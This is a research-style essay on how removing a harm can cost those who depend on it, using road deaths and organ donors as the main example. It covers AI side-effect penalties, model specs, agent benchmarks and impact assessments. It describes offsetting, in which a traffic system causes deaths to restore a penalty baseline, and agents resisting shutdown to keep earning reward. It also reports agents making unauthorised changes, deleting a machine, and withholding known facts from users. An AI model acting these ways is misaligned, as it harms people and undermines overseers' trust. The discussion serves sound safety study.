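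Penalizing the system for lost organ donors would not change its behavior at any reasonable weight λ. A road-death donor supplies about 3.3 organs, so λ would be 3.3 if every organ saved a life. That is below the threshold even for helmetless motorcyclists. The designers would have to value a donor at more than twice that generous estimate before the penalty had any effect, and the system would then let people die whom it would otherwise have saved.

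The switch is abrupt because the reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to N. If each lost donor added more to the penalty than the one before, the system would stop partway. But a similar threshold appeared in Turner and colleagues' experiments, where the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1, because reaching it ended the episode and reduced the value of every extra goal to zero.

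Designers often begin with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight by one step can take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing harmful side effects. The traffic example has no useful weight between the two.

*Offsetting* means undoing the good results of a task to get back to the baseline. Suppose λ is 10 and the system prevents 1,000 deaths in its first year, which leaves the total number of donors 44 below the baseline. In the second year it has no more deaths to prevent, but the designers penalize it again for the 44 missing donors. The system could now mistime the signals and cause 1,000 deaths that would not otherwise have happened, which would supply the 44 donors. It would lose no points for these deaths, because the designers rewarded it for preventing deaths and forgot to subtract points for causing them.

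| Choice in the second year | First-year score | Second-year score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the roads safe | 560 | −440 | 120 |
| Cause 1,000 deaths | 560 | 0 | 560 |

This case is invented, but Krakovna and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2018 with a vase on a conveyor belt. With an inaction baseline, agents took the vase off the belt to collect the reward, then put it back so that it fell and broke, as it would have without them.

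The stepwise baseline prevents this, because the 44 donors are missing whether or not the system acts in the second year. But it also removes any reason to offset the loss harmlessly, as the traffic system might do by persuading more people to register as donors. Recruiting 44 extra donors would bring the second-year penalty down to zero under the inaction baseline, but would not reduce it under the stepwise baseline. If the penalty applied to change in either direction, the stepwise baseline would even penalize the system for the new donors.

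Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the result of its task lasts. In the traffic example, the designers would give it 1,000 points in the second year if the 1,000 people were still better off on balance. That year, the agent would get 560 points for keeping the roads safe, none for causing 1,000 deaths, and 1,000 for recruiting 44 donors, ignoring any deduction for recruiting them. These rewards rank the three options correctly as long as λ is below 22.7.

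Lindner and colleagues objected that an agent with such a reward gains by preventing people from switching it off, since it keeps receiving reward while it runs. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was "still an unsolved problem". They proposed working out which changes are consequences of completing the task and forbidding the agent to interfere with those. Fewer donors are a consequence of fewer deaths, so the traffic system would not try to end the shortage, either by killing people or by recruiting donors.

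### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

An AI system could instead try to work out which parts of the status quo people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to do this from a single observation. If a robot enters a room where someone has been walking around for a while and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle, it can infer that the person has been avoiding the vase.

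The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for a certain number of steps and has mostly chosen actions that suit her preferences, θ. For each possible θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the observed state:

P(observed state | θ) = sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in that state

It then looks for the θ that makes the observed state most likely. The robot combines these inferred preferences with its instructions:

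Final reward = inferred reward + λ × instructed reward

Unlike a general penalty on change, this method can recognise side effects that people want. In one test, Alice had put a battery in a toy train to keep it running. Agents with side-effect penalties treated the use of another battery as damage, so they let the train stop unless their instructions mentioned the train. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered a new battery.

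The robot also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. It had observed that the train was running and that there was one battery fewer, and wanting to get rid of batteries explains that almost as well as wanting the train to run. Alice had accepted losing a battery to get the train running, but the algorithm treated the loss as something she wanted.

It could make the same mistake about road deaths. It would observe many deaths each year and hospitals well organised to recover organs from the victims. It might see the same things in a society that wanted organs or in one that wanted to travel and had not found a safe way to do it.

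The algorithm's choice of explanation depends on what it assumes people could have done. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that people badly want safe roads or that they hardly care. If it assumes that they could have made the roads safe at any time, today's number of road deaths might have a probability of 5% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second. It would then put the odds at ten to one that people hardly care. If it takes into account that the technology did not exist until recently, the probability might be 50% under both hypotheses, and the number of deaths would not be evidence for either one.

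Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm an accurate model of how its small world worked, but nobody has such a model of a country's roads. The algorithm also needs to know how long people have been acting. When the researchers told it that Alice had spent 100 steps collecting only two apples, it inferred that she didn't care much about apples. People have been dying on the roads for more than a century, so an algorithm that underestimated how hard those deaths were to prevent could infer that people didn't care much about preventing them.

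Even a deliberate choice can mislead an algorithm that infers what people want from the results of their choices. Deaths and organ donations both rose after American states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws. The algorithm would need the record of the debates, not just those numbers, to tell that legislators wanted to give riders more freedom rather than to obtain more organs.

People in a country also have different interests and unequal power. If planners build expressways through poor neighbourhoods because the residents can't stop them, an algorithm that assumes one person shaped the country might infer that everyone wanted the roads there. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, but they did not test this.

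### Side effects in language-model agents

Most of the results above come from *gridworlds*, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. They include the 2018 and 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the tests in *Conservative Agency*, and Shah and colleagues' work with vases and batteries. Even in a gridworld, the exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version could run on the puzzle, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

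Researchers have since applied some of these methods to harder simulations. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation scales to more complex environments. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) inferred a skill for a simulated robot from a single state. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents and proved that an agent always chooses the cautious default action once the penalty's weight is high enough.

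Language-model agents can now change real files, accounts and calendars, so more ordinary side effects have become a practical concern. In tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on Microsoft's cloud service, and could not restore it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such mistakes more systematically. Its researchers gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they listed the changes the user had authorised, then checked the agent's actions against the list. For example, an agent might cancel one meeting as requested but also the rest of the series.

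The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Companies have since released stronger models, so these rates may be out of date, but the gap between the two models shows that an agent with a high success rate may still make unauthorised changes often.

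Much of the trouble came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The agents acted without asking in 38.8% of these cases, although the researchers had told them to ask. In a smaller study of three models, requiring confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71%. It also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

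The benchmark tests whether an agent stays within its user's permission, so a perfect score gives no evidence about whether the agent removes a benefit that other people depend on. If a patient asks an assistant to appeal against a denied insurance claim and it files only that appeal, it makes no unauthorised change. If millions of patients did the same, premiums would rise a little for everyone, but every assistant would still have a perfect score.

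### Four ways to design the system

The simplest design ignores dependencies and rewards the traffic system only for the deaths it avoids. For road deaths this leads to the right action, because the lost organs would have to be worth far more than any plausible estimate to outweigh the lives saved. It would lead to the wrong action if a lost benefit outweighed the harm. The design also gives transplant programmes no warning, so they may not look for other donors until the shortage has begun.

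If designers include the dependency in the objective, the system will account for it but will also have a reason to preserve the harm. The designers also need a common unit for organs, fines and jobs, and a crude measure can hide important differences. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose designers penalise the total mass of its waste. This penalty may favour a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen.

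Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a way to avoid setting a weight. The system puts its task first and reduces side effects only if the loss in task performance stays within a fixed allowance, or *slack*. But if the traffic system could prevent 10,000 deaths, a slack of 1% would allow it to leave 100 people unprotected. It would choose helmetless motorcyclists, because their deaths would supply the most donors, about 12. Even with no slack, if it could save either a driver or a helmetless motorcyclist but not both, it would save the driver, because the motorcyclist is more likely to become a donor.

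A firm rule could prevent this. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that an agent built to maximise reward follows the logic of act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its total consequences, and that designers may do better to constrain what the agent can do. They could forbid the traffic system to consider anyone's value as a donor when deciding whom to protect. But the donor penalty would then influence almost no decisions.

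A third design forecasts the loss but keeps the forecast out of the system's decisions. Before deployment, a separate model might predict that preventing 10,000 deaths would reduce the number of donors by 140 to 440 a year, depending on how many other donors replaced those lost. Hospitals could prepare, and the forecast would not make any driver less safe. But it could be badly wrong, as the early models of chickenpox and shingles were, or nobody might act on it.

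The forecast could also accidentally affect how the system manages traffic. If the designers rewarded the traffic system for accurate forecasts of donor numbers, it could improve its accuracy by letting more people die when the number of donors fell below the forecast. The designers can avoid this by training the forecasting model separately and giving it no control over traffic.

The fourth design leaves the weighing to people. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large side-effect penalty as a sign that the system needs feedback from its designers, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with the preferences it has inferred, and ask her what to do. People could then consider what a penalty leaves out, such as whether the losers agreed to the risk or could be compensated.

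People can't make these decisions one crash at a time. A car has a fraction of a second to brake, and if a system could prevent 10,000 deaths a year, about 27 people would die each day it waited for an answer. The people it asked might also have a stake in the harm. A mayor whose town depends on speeding fines is a poor judge of whether cars should stop speeding. Transplant patients may have no say if the system consults only its owner.

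For road deaths, the best arrangement combines the last two designs. The traffic system focuses on preventing deaths, while a separate model forecasts the loss of donor organs and public officials decide before deployment how to respond. The traffic system's designers can still penalise damage caused by its methods, such as blocking ambulances, because the system can avoid that damage without letting anyone die.

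Chickenpox is a harder case, because forecasts in 2009 suggested that vaccinating children might cause more harm through extra shingles cases than it prevented by reducing chickenpox. An AI system with those forecasts in its objective might have advised against vaccinating children, as the human advisers did. People could still have authorised a regional trial to test the forecasts, but a system with a fixed penalty on extra shingles cases would have had no reason to suggest one.

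## Whether an AI system should report a dependency it notices

Officials get a forecast of lost organ donors only if someone asks for one, but a language-model agent might notice the dependency without being asked. Suppose a road agency uses such an agent to retime its traffic signals, and the agent finds hospital records showing that many local donors died in crashes. It can tell the agency that fewer crashes will mean fewer donors and still prevent every crash it can. Reporting the dependency, unlike a penalty for side effects, gives the agent no reason to protect people less.

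The case for reporting rests on three premises: the *operator*, meaning the organisation that runs the system, does not know about the dependency; knowing about it could change a decision; and telling the operator has little downside.

### Testing the case for reporting

A road agency may well not know that preventing crashes reduces the supply of donor organs. The link is public knowledge, but cost-benefit analyses of helmet laws still left it out. A hospital that buys software to prevent billing errors, by contrast, knows it will need fewer billing staff, and may have bought the software for that reason.

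An AI system's report of a dependency can be useful even if it doesn't change the decision about removing the harm. A road agency should keep preventing crashes even if it learns that fewer crashes will mean fewer organ donors, but a transplant programme that expects fewer young donors could buy organ-preservation machines sooner. In this case the report is useful only if someone at the agency passes it on to the transplant programme, and road engineers don't normally contact transplant surgeons.

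The claim that telling people has little downside is the weakest of the three. Reading a warning takes seconds, but a mistaken one can do harm for years, as the early forecasts about chickenpox and shingles did. An AI system that reports a dependency should therefore state which assumption its forecast depends on most, so that people know what to test before they act.

### What developers ask of their models

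OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle on side effects in September 2025, as its models began to take actions as well as chat. Under the version published that October (OpenAI, 2025), models should prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and other people. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. These all result directly from a model's actions, while a fall in organ donations is a much less direct effect.

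A passage on honesty in the same version goes further. Its default is for the model to give "a legible accounting of (potential) side effects" of its advice or actions, especially those that the request does not clearly imply, with the key points first. Read literally, this covers the lost donors, but an operator can switch the default off with an explicit instruction.

OpenAI also limited what a model may do with such information. A model must not adopt its own goals, and the rules specifically exclude whistleblowing. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer mentions the heavy regulation, but opening with ethical questions breaks the rules. By analogy, the signal-timing agent could mention the donors but should not lecture the agency about them.

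OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then, including on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section on human oversight tells models to make errors and risks visible. Fewer crashes would foreseeably mean fewer donors, so the new wording seems to favour reporting the dependency.

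OpenAI's new Model Spec may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. A dependency is a difficult case because the loss falls on strangers and results from the AI doing its job well.

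Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), separates reporting a problem from acting on it. It says that when a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix) other bugs it notices". If Claude disagrees with how the user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should still do it the user's way.

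Claude should mention the other bugs because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. That reason doesn't extend easily to organ supply, which is not one of a road agency's goals. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, "without representing their interests in the negotiation". Transplant patients are further removed than the other side in a negotiation, since they aren't part of the conversation. Both companies' rules therefore give stronger support for telling an operator about its own losses than about other people's.

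### Objections to reporting

Too many warnings would make people ignore all of them. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, and 20 of them involve a dependency worth reporting. It reports 18 of the 20, but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980 tasks, or 49 times. Only 18 of its 67 reports, about 27%, are worth reading. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1%, or about 10 tasks, would raise that share to about 64%.

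Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. OpenAI likewise warned that frequent requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. A note at the end of a task is less disruptive than an alert that stops the work, but it still has to be rare.

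Another objection is that everything has endless consequences, and an agent could invent a story about any of them. A chain of five causal links, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of holding. The link from road deaths to the supply of donated organs is short, and researchers have measured it. It would be much more speculative to warn that safer cars will close repair shops, which will reduce a town's tax revenue and eventually make its schools worse. An agent can avoid most such speculation by stopping at the first link for which it has no evidence.

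Reports of this kind also tend to favour leaving things as they are, because they describe what will be lost when somebody is about to remove a harm, and nobody gets a matching report about the people who will die during a month's delay. An agent should therefore state the benefit and the loss in the same sentence, as in "Preventing 10,000 deaths a year will mean about 440 fewer organ donors." On its own, "There will be 440 fewer organ donors a year" sounds like an argument against safer roads.

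Finally, a report could help people who want the harm to continue. Philip Morris used its study of early deaths and public savings to lobby the Czech government, and a town that depends on speeding fines could use a revenue forecast in the same way. But such groups usually know where their money comes from. Patients on a waiting list and claims specialists are more likely to be caught by surprise, so they have more to gain from a report. If the beneficiaries had never noticed the dependency, however, the report might create a lobby, as Gans feared would happen with poverty.

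### When a report is worth making

Whether to report should depend on the size of the loss, how likely it is, how much time there is to prepare, and whether anyone can do something about it. If nobody can act, even a large and certain loss is not worth reporting for this purpose. A rough way to combine the four is:

Value of report = loss × probability of the loss × share that preparation could avoid × chance that the report prompts the preparation − cost of reading and checking it

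Less time to prepare reduces the share that anyone could avoid. The table applies the test to three cases. The organ figures come from the earlier estimate, and the other two cases are invented.

| Case | Size of loss | Likelihood | Time to prepare | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer roads prevent 10,000 deaths a year | About 1,450 organs a year before replacement | High | Years | Transplant programmes |
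| A parking app cuts a city's tickets by a fifth | 0.2% of revenue, if parking fines supply 1% | High | Months | City council |
| Software halves a hospital's denied claims | Work for 20 of 40 billing staff | Moderate, since insurers may dispute more claims | Months | Hospital managers and the staff |

The organ report easily passes. Suppose the loss is 90% likely, preparation could replace an extra 5% of the organs, and the report has a 10% chance of prompting that preparation. The expected gain is 1,450 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 6.5 organs a year, for perhaps a few days of checking.

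The same report would be pointless from a single city. If an agent's signal timings prevent 20 deaths a year there, the supply falls by about one donor, too few for a transplant programme to plan around. But if 500 cities use the same system and every agent stays silent, nobody reports the loss of 440 donors. The company that sells the system is better placed to add up the effect and report it once. Similarly, if an assistant that writes insurance appeals told each patient that appeals may raise premiums, it would only discourage people with valid claims. Its developer could usefully tell regulators how many appeals to expect.

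The parking report is hardly worth making in a typical city, where the finance office will notice a 0.2% shortfall and can cover it. In a town that gets 40% of its revenue from parking fines, the same app would cut revenue by 8%, and the council would benefit from knowing before it set the next budget.

In the billing case, the managers already expect to need fewer people, but the 20 staff may not know, and they need time to retrain. US federal law generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff only when it affects at least 50 people at one site, so it would not protect them. A useful report from the AI system would therefore remind the managers that the staff need early notice, instead of repeating what the managers know about costs.

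### Who should be told

Doctors face a similar choice when a scan for one problem reveals another, called an *incidental finding*. They generally tell patients about findings that are serious and treatable, but they don't pursue every small spot. The Fleischner Society, a group of chest imaging specialists, advised in 2017 against routine follow-up of a single solid lung nodule smaller than 6 mm in a low-risk patient. Patients can sometimes decline to know. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genes check 56 of them for dangerous variants, whatever the patient wanted, but a year later it let patients opt out.

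An operator could reasonably opt out of reports about its own losses in the same way. But a road agency that declines reports about organ donors gives up information that matters mainly to other people.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States gives engineers a duty beyond the client by putting public safety, health and welfare first. When overruling an engineer endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". This duty is closer to what transplant patients need, but it is not a perfect fit because the code is concerned with dangers such as a weak bridge, while safer signals reduce an incidental supply of donor organs.

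Outsiders also have less reason to trust a report from an AI agent than one from an engineer, who has a licence to lose and can answer questions about the evidence. An agent may have misread a spreadsheet or believed a false document that somebody planted, and copies of it could send the same mistaken letter to thousands of hospitals. For now, the agent should tell the operator, name the people who might need to know, and leave it to a person to contact them.

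Reporting a dependency to the operator works badly if the operator profits from the harm. Surgical complications, for example, can make privately insured patients more profitable for a hospital. An AI agent that prevents infections might report this to the hospital, which could then use the agent less. Staying silent would not protect patients much, since the hospital's finance department can discover this too. The information is more useful to insurers, who could change their contracts so that the hospital no longer loses money by preventing infections.

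An operator can also tell the agent not to mention the subject. OpenAI allowed this in 2025, as long as the instruction was explicit. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow restrictive instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. If a hospital told an assistant not to discuss staffing plans with employees, the assistant would probably comply under either set of rules.

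An agent's own reports therefore can't be the main safeguard against an operator that profits from the harm. A regulator or an insurer would have to ask about the dependency before deployment, as part of an impact assessment. The agent could still refuse to lie if either asked it directly.

### What experiments have tested

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether AI agents notice and report the indirect effects of doing their tasks well, though several have examined simpler failures.

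*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes two runs of a shopping task in which an agent helped a user who was considering returning some items and cancelling others. In one run, the user learned of a constraint on cancellations that mattered to the choice and decided to make only the return. In the other, the researchers made the agent write private notes before answering. The agent noted the relevant facts but left the constraint out of its reply, and the user confirmed the cancellation. The runs illustrate that an agent can have information and not pass it on, though two runs can't establish how common this is.

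Agents also miss information that their tools don't show. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents changed the wrong customer's account when a search returned that customer first and hid a second match. Displaying every match reduced the errors. A traffic agent that sees only crash data would similarly be unlikely to notice the organ donors. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents took irreversible actions that affected users without recognising that they were exceeding their competence. It is therefore doubtful that they would reliably recognise more distant effects.

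*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a broader test published by OpenAI, used 596 short conversations to measure how often models complied with the company's rules, the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The conversations were text-only, and OpenAI tests agents separately and internally, so these scores don't measure whether an agent that has just finished a long task will mention who lost out because of it.

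Researchers could directly test whether an agent reports dependencies by giving it a job, such as retiming traffic signals, and files from which it could work out the dependency. A second version of each job would have similar files but no dependency worth reporting. Researchers would count the real dependencies the agent reported and the false alarms it raised, and check its estimates of how large the dependencies were. Most jobs should have no dependency worth reporting, as in ordinary work, because otherwise an agent that warned about everything would score well.

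After each job, the researchers could ask the agent who might lose from its work. If it names the transplant patients only then, it was able to work out the dependency but didn't volunteer it. The researchers should also compare how many simulated crashes the agent prevents with and without the hospital files. If it prevents fewer after reading them, knowing about the donors has changed how it treats drivers. Some runs could give the agent an operator that profits from the harm, or one that has asked not to hear bad news.

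## How an impact assessment could find these dependencies

An AI agent's silence about a dependency matters less if someone looked for it before deployment. Companies and public bodies already do impact assessments of many AI systems, and some laws require them. Most of the questions in these assessments are about what happens when a system makes mistakes or treats people unfairly, but an institution that depends on a harm loses out when the system works and removes that harm.

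### How often assessors miss them

*Holding the keys to health* (Dean, Wray and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature on automated vehicles and public health. Of the 43 relevant papers and reports it found, 37 dealt with road safety, six with employment and one with organ transplants.

The search method weakens these numbers as evidence that researchers overlooked the organ supply. A first search for automated vehicles returned tens of thousands of results, and Dean and colleagues narrowed it by adding terms for health, equity, road safety, the built environment and a few other subjects. A search for road safety will find papers on road safety, and their description mentions no term for transplants. The count of one may also be too low, because their list of results credits the point about organs to one article while their text cites a different one.

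In their review, Dean and colleagues mapped how automated vehicles could affect health, and noted that fewer collisions would leave fewer organs for transplant. The helmet-law cost-benefit analyses that left out organ supply are better evidence of neglect than this review, because those analysts were adding up the effects of a particular policy.

### What current assessments ask

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* of the Act applies this requirement to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those groups risk. They must also explain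 how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong.

The question about affected groups could reveal a dependency. Suppose an agency with a fixed budget uses AI to stop wrongly refusing disability benefits. A careful official would list the applicants who gain, and might also list existing recipients whose payments will shrink. But nothing in the article prompts the official to consider the existing recipients.

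For road safety, nobody has to answer the question. Article 27 exempts AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example. Robotaxis fall outside Article 27 because the EU regulates vehicles through separate type-approval laws. The European Commission's *Article 109* amends one of those laws so that officials who write technical rules for vehicles must consider the AI Act's requirements for the design of high-risk systems, but those requirements do not include the impact assessment.

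The duty to carry out the assessments was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments published nine days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union also decided that assessors may refer to a data protection assessment they have already done instead of repeating it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this shortcut could reduce the assessment to data protection. National governments may be able to ask for more, since Article 27 sets only a minimum, according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*.

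Canada's federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they automate decisions about the public. The tool has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. Departments must answer whether the project will greatly change the number or roles of their staff, according to the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024). Their answer would reveal the loss of work for clerks who correct errors. Departments also rate effects on people's economic interests and list whom they consulted, and unions are one of the options.

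The Canadian form is much less likely to reveal losses outside the department, because most of its questions concern the people whose cases the system handles. Its scoring rules make this worse, because an official who doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, a department that never looked for a loss therefore gets the same score as one that looked and found none.

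The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a department's plan to use machine learning to sort a backlog of employment insurance cases that needed recalculating. The department listed a smaller backlog and a lighter workload for officers as benefits. They probably are, but an officer hired to clear the backlog might disagree, because their job may depend on it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines an interested party as any person or organisation that can affect a decision, can be affected by it, or believes itself to be affected. Transplant patients and towns that rely on revenue from fines both fit this definition. The introduction mentions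 "unwanted reductions in workforce" as a concern.

The standard's checklist of harms and benefits is less helpful here. It covers objectives such as fairness, privacy, security and environmental impact, according to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS. An assessor could work through all of these for a robotaxi without thinking of a transplant waiting list.

American regulators come closest to looking for these dependencies. Federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules, following guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB told them to consider "ancillary benefits and countervailing risks", meaning side benefits and new dangers that a rule might bring. When drafting its replacement, *Circular No. A-4* (2023), OMB proposed "additional benefits and costs" instead, because it saw no meaningful difference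 between direct and indirect effects. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, objected that the difference was fundamental.

The government withdrew the 2023 version of Circular A-4 in January 2025, and an executive order restored the 2003 text (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Under either version, an agency that required crash-prevention technology would have to count the lost donor organs if it noticed them. But a company that launches robotaxis is not making a federal rule, so it does not have to do the analysis. Agencies may also be doing less of it. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* criticises a decision that in effect excludes cost-benefit analysis for a core set of environmental rules.

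### Risk trade-off analysis

The idea of a countervailing risk comes from *Risk Versus Risk* (1995), a book edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. Graham was running the White House office that reviews regulations when OMB issued the 2003 guidance. In the book, the *target risk* is the danger a policy is meant to reduce, and a *countervailing risk* is any danger the policy increases. The book sorts countervailing risks by type and by who bears them.

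| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Chlorine in drinking water kills germs but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. This is a risk substitution, because the people protected from the germs are the same people exposed to the by-products. Safer roads prevent deaths from injury but lead to more deaths from organ failure among other people, which is a risk transformation.

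After identifying the countervailing risks, the analyst compares them with the target risk by likelihood, severity, number of people affected, timing, and strength of evidence. The analyst then looks for a "risk-superior" option that reduces both kinds of risk. For roads, that could mean introducing automated vehicles while paying for more machines that keep donated organs in good condition.

Graham and Wiener also explained why officials miss these risks. Most agencies have a narrow job, and the people who will bear the new risk often have no say in the decision. Both explanations fit organ donation, since a road agency is not responsible for transplants and patients waiting for an organ have no reason to attend a meeting about traffic signals.

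Richard Revesz and Samuel Rascoff objected in 2002 that this kind of analysis is biased against regulation, because analysts search hard for new risks and neglect unplanned benefits. Revesz headed the same White House office when OMB rewrote the guidance in 2023. An assessor can respond to the objection by looking for both. For example, fewer crashes would also shorten emergency room waits, and the assessment should include that benefit along with the loss of donor organs.

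Risk trade-off analysis would reveal only some of these dependencies. Graham and Wiener were concerned with risks to health and the environment, so a strict version of their method would exclude a town's lost fines or a mechanic's lost job. An analyst who looks for dangers that a policy creates may also overlook a benefit that it ends. A braking system that prevents fatal crashes may reduce the supply of donor kidneys, for example, but it doesn't cause kidney failure in the way that chlorine produces by-products. An assessor could ask more directly, "If this system works perfectly, who will stop receiving something they now rely on?" None of the forms above includes this question, and adding it would take one line.

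### Following money and materials

An assessor could start with budgets, audited accounts, invoices and hospital records, because many of the things an institution gets from a harm are recorded when they change hands.

The assessor takes one unit of the harm, such as a crash, and lists everything that leaves the scene. An injured person goes to hospital and occasionally becomes an organ donor. A tow truck takes the car to a repair shop or a scrapyard. The police report may lead to a fine, which a court and a town share. The assessor traces each of these to whoever uses it or spends the money, then divides its yearly total by the number of crashes that year to get the yield. If towing companies earn $2 million from 10,000 crashes, the yield is $200 per crash.

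Income alone does not prove reliance, so the assessor also has to check what the recipient does with it. In one year, Henderson, Louisiana, could have collected far less in fines and still covered its spending.

This method misses benefits that nobody buys, sells or records. Exposure to children with chickenpox can boost an adult's immunity, unreliable engines used to give pilots practice, and courts have spare time because most people with a grievance never sue. Accounts can also combine too much, as census figures do when they add speeding fines to penalties unrelated to driving.

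### Asking the people who receive them

Interviews can reveal some of what the accounts leave out. The assessor starts with the recipients already identified and asks each one what would change if the harm fell by half next year. The assessor then asks what they would use instead, how long the replacement would take to arrange and what it would cost. The answers give a first estimate of the replacement share. The assessor also asks each person who else would notice the change, and stops when several interviews in a row produce no new names.

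The wording of questions matters because people may deny it if asked whether they benefit from car crashes, but a finance director can easily answer a question about next year's budget. Asking people at different levels also helps. A hospital's managers may think only of income from crash victims, while a trauma surgeon may worry about getting enough practice.

People can exaggerate a loss if they hope for compensation or want to stop the project, so the assessor should compare their answers with the records. Many of those who benefit can't answer. A person whose kidneys will fail in 2031 doesn't know it yet, and most savers don't know that other customers' overdraft fees pay for their free accounts. The assessor needs a representative for these people, such as a patients' group or a consumer organisation.

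### Modelling what builds up over time

A loss may take years to appear, because people often have a reserve or a queue between the harm and the benefit. A *stock-and-flow model* tracks this. A *stock* is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of patients on a waiting list, and *flows* are the additions and removals each year:

Patients next year = patients now + new patients − transplants − patients who die or become too ill

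Suppose a region has 1,000 patients waiting for a transplant. Each year 500 join the list, 400 receive a transplant, and 10% of those waiting, or 100, die or become too ill, so the list stays at 1,000. Safer roads then reduce transplants by 14 a year, about the same proportion as the 3.4% national fall estimated earlier for 10,000 fewer road deaths. The list grows to 1,014 after one year and about 1,057 after five, and eventually settles at 1,140.

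In the first year after the change, 100 patients still die or become too ill. The annual number rises to about 106 in the sixth year and 114 in the long run. An evaluation that ended after a year would find a slightly longer list and no extra deaths, so it would miss the eventual increase of 14 patients a year. It would also miss any response that takes time, such as more people offering to become living donors.

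To build such a model, the assessor needs the current size of each stock, the flows, and an estimate of how people will react. The assessor should draw the stocks and flows, check that the model reproduces past years, and run it with and without the AI system. The assessor should then vary each assumption to see which one changes the answer most. For example, the early chickenpox models' forecast of a shingles epidemic depended heavily on how much protection exposure was assumed to give. A model contains only what its builder thought to include, so it is more useful for measuring a known dependency than for finding a new one.

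### Studying earlier falls in the harm

Sometimes the harm has already fallen suddenly somewhere for a reason unrelated to the benefit. The assessor can then measure what happened to the benefit and estimate the replacement share:

Replacement share = 1 − (actual loss ÷ loss expected from the yield)

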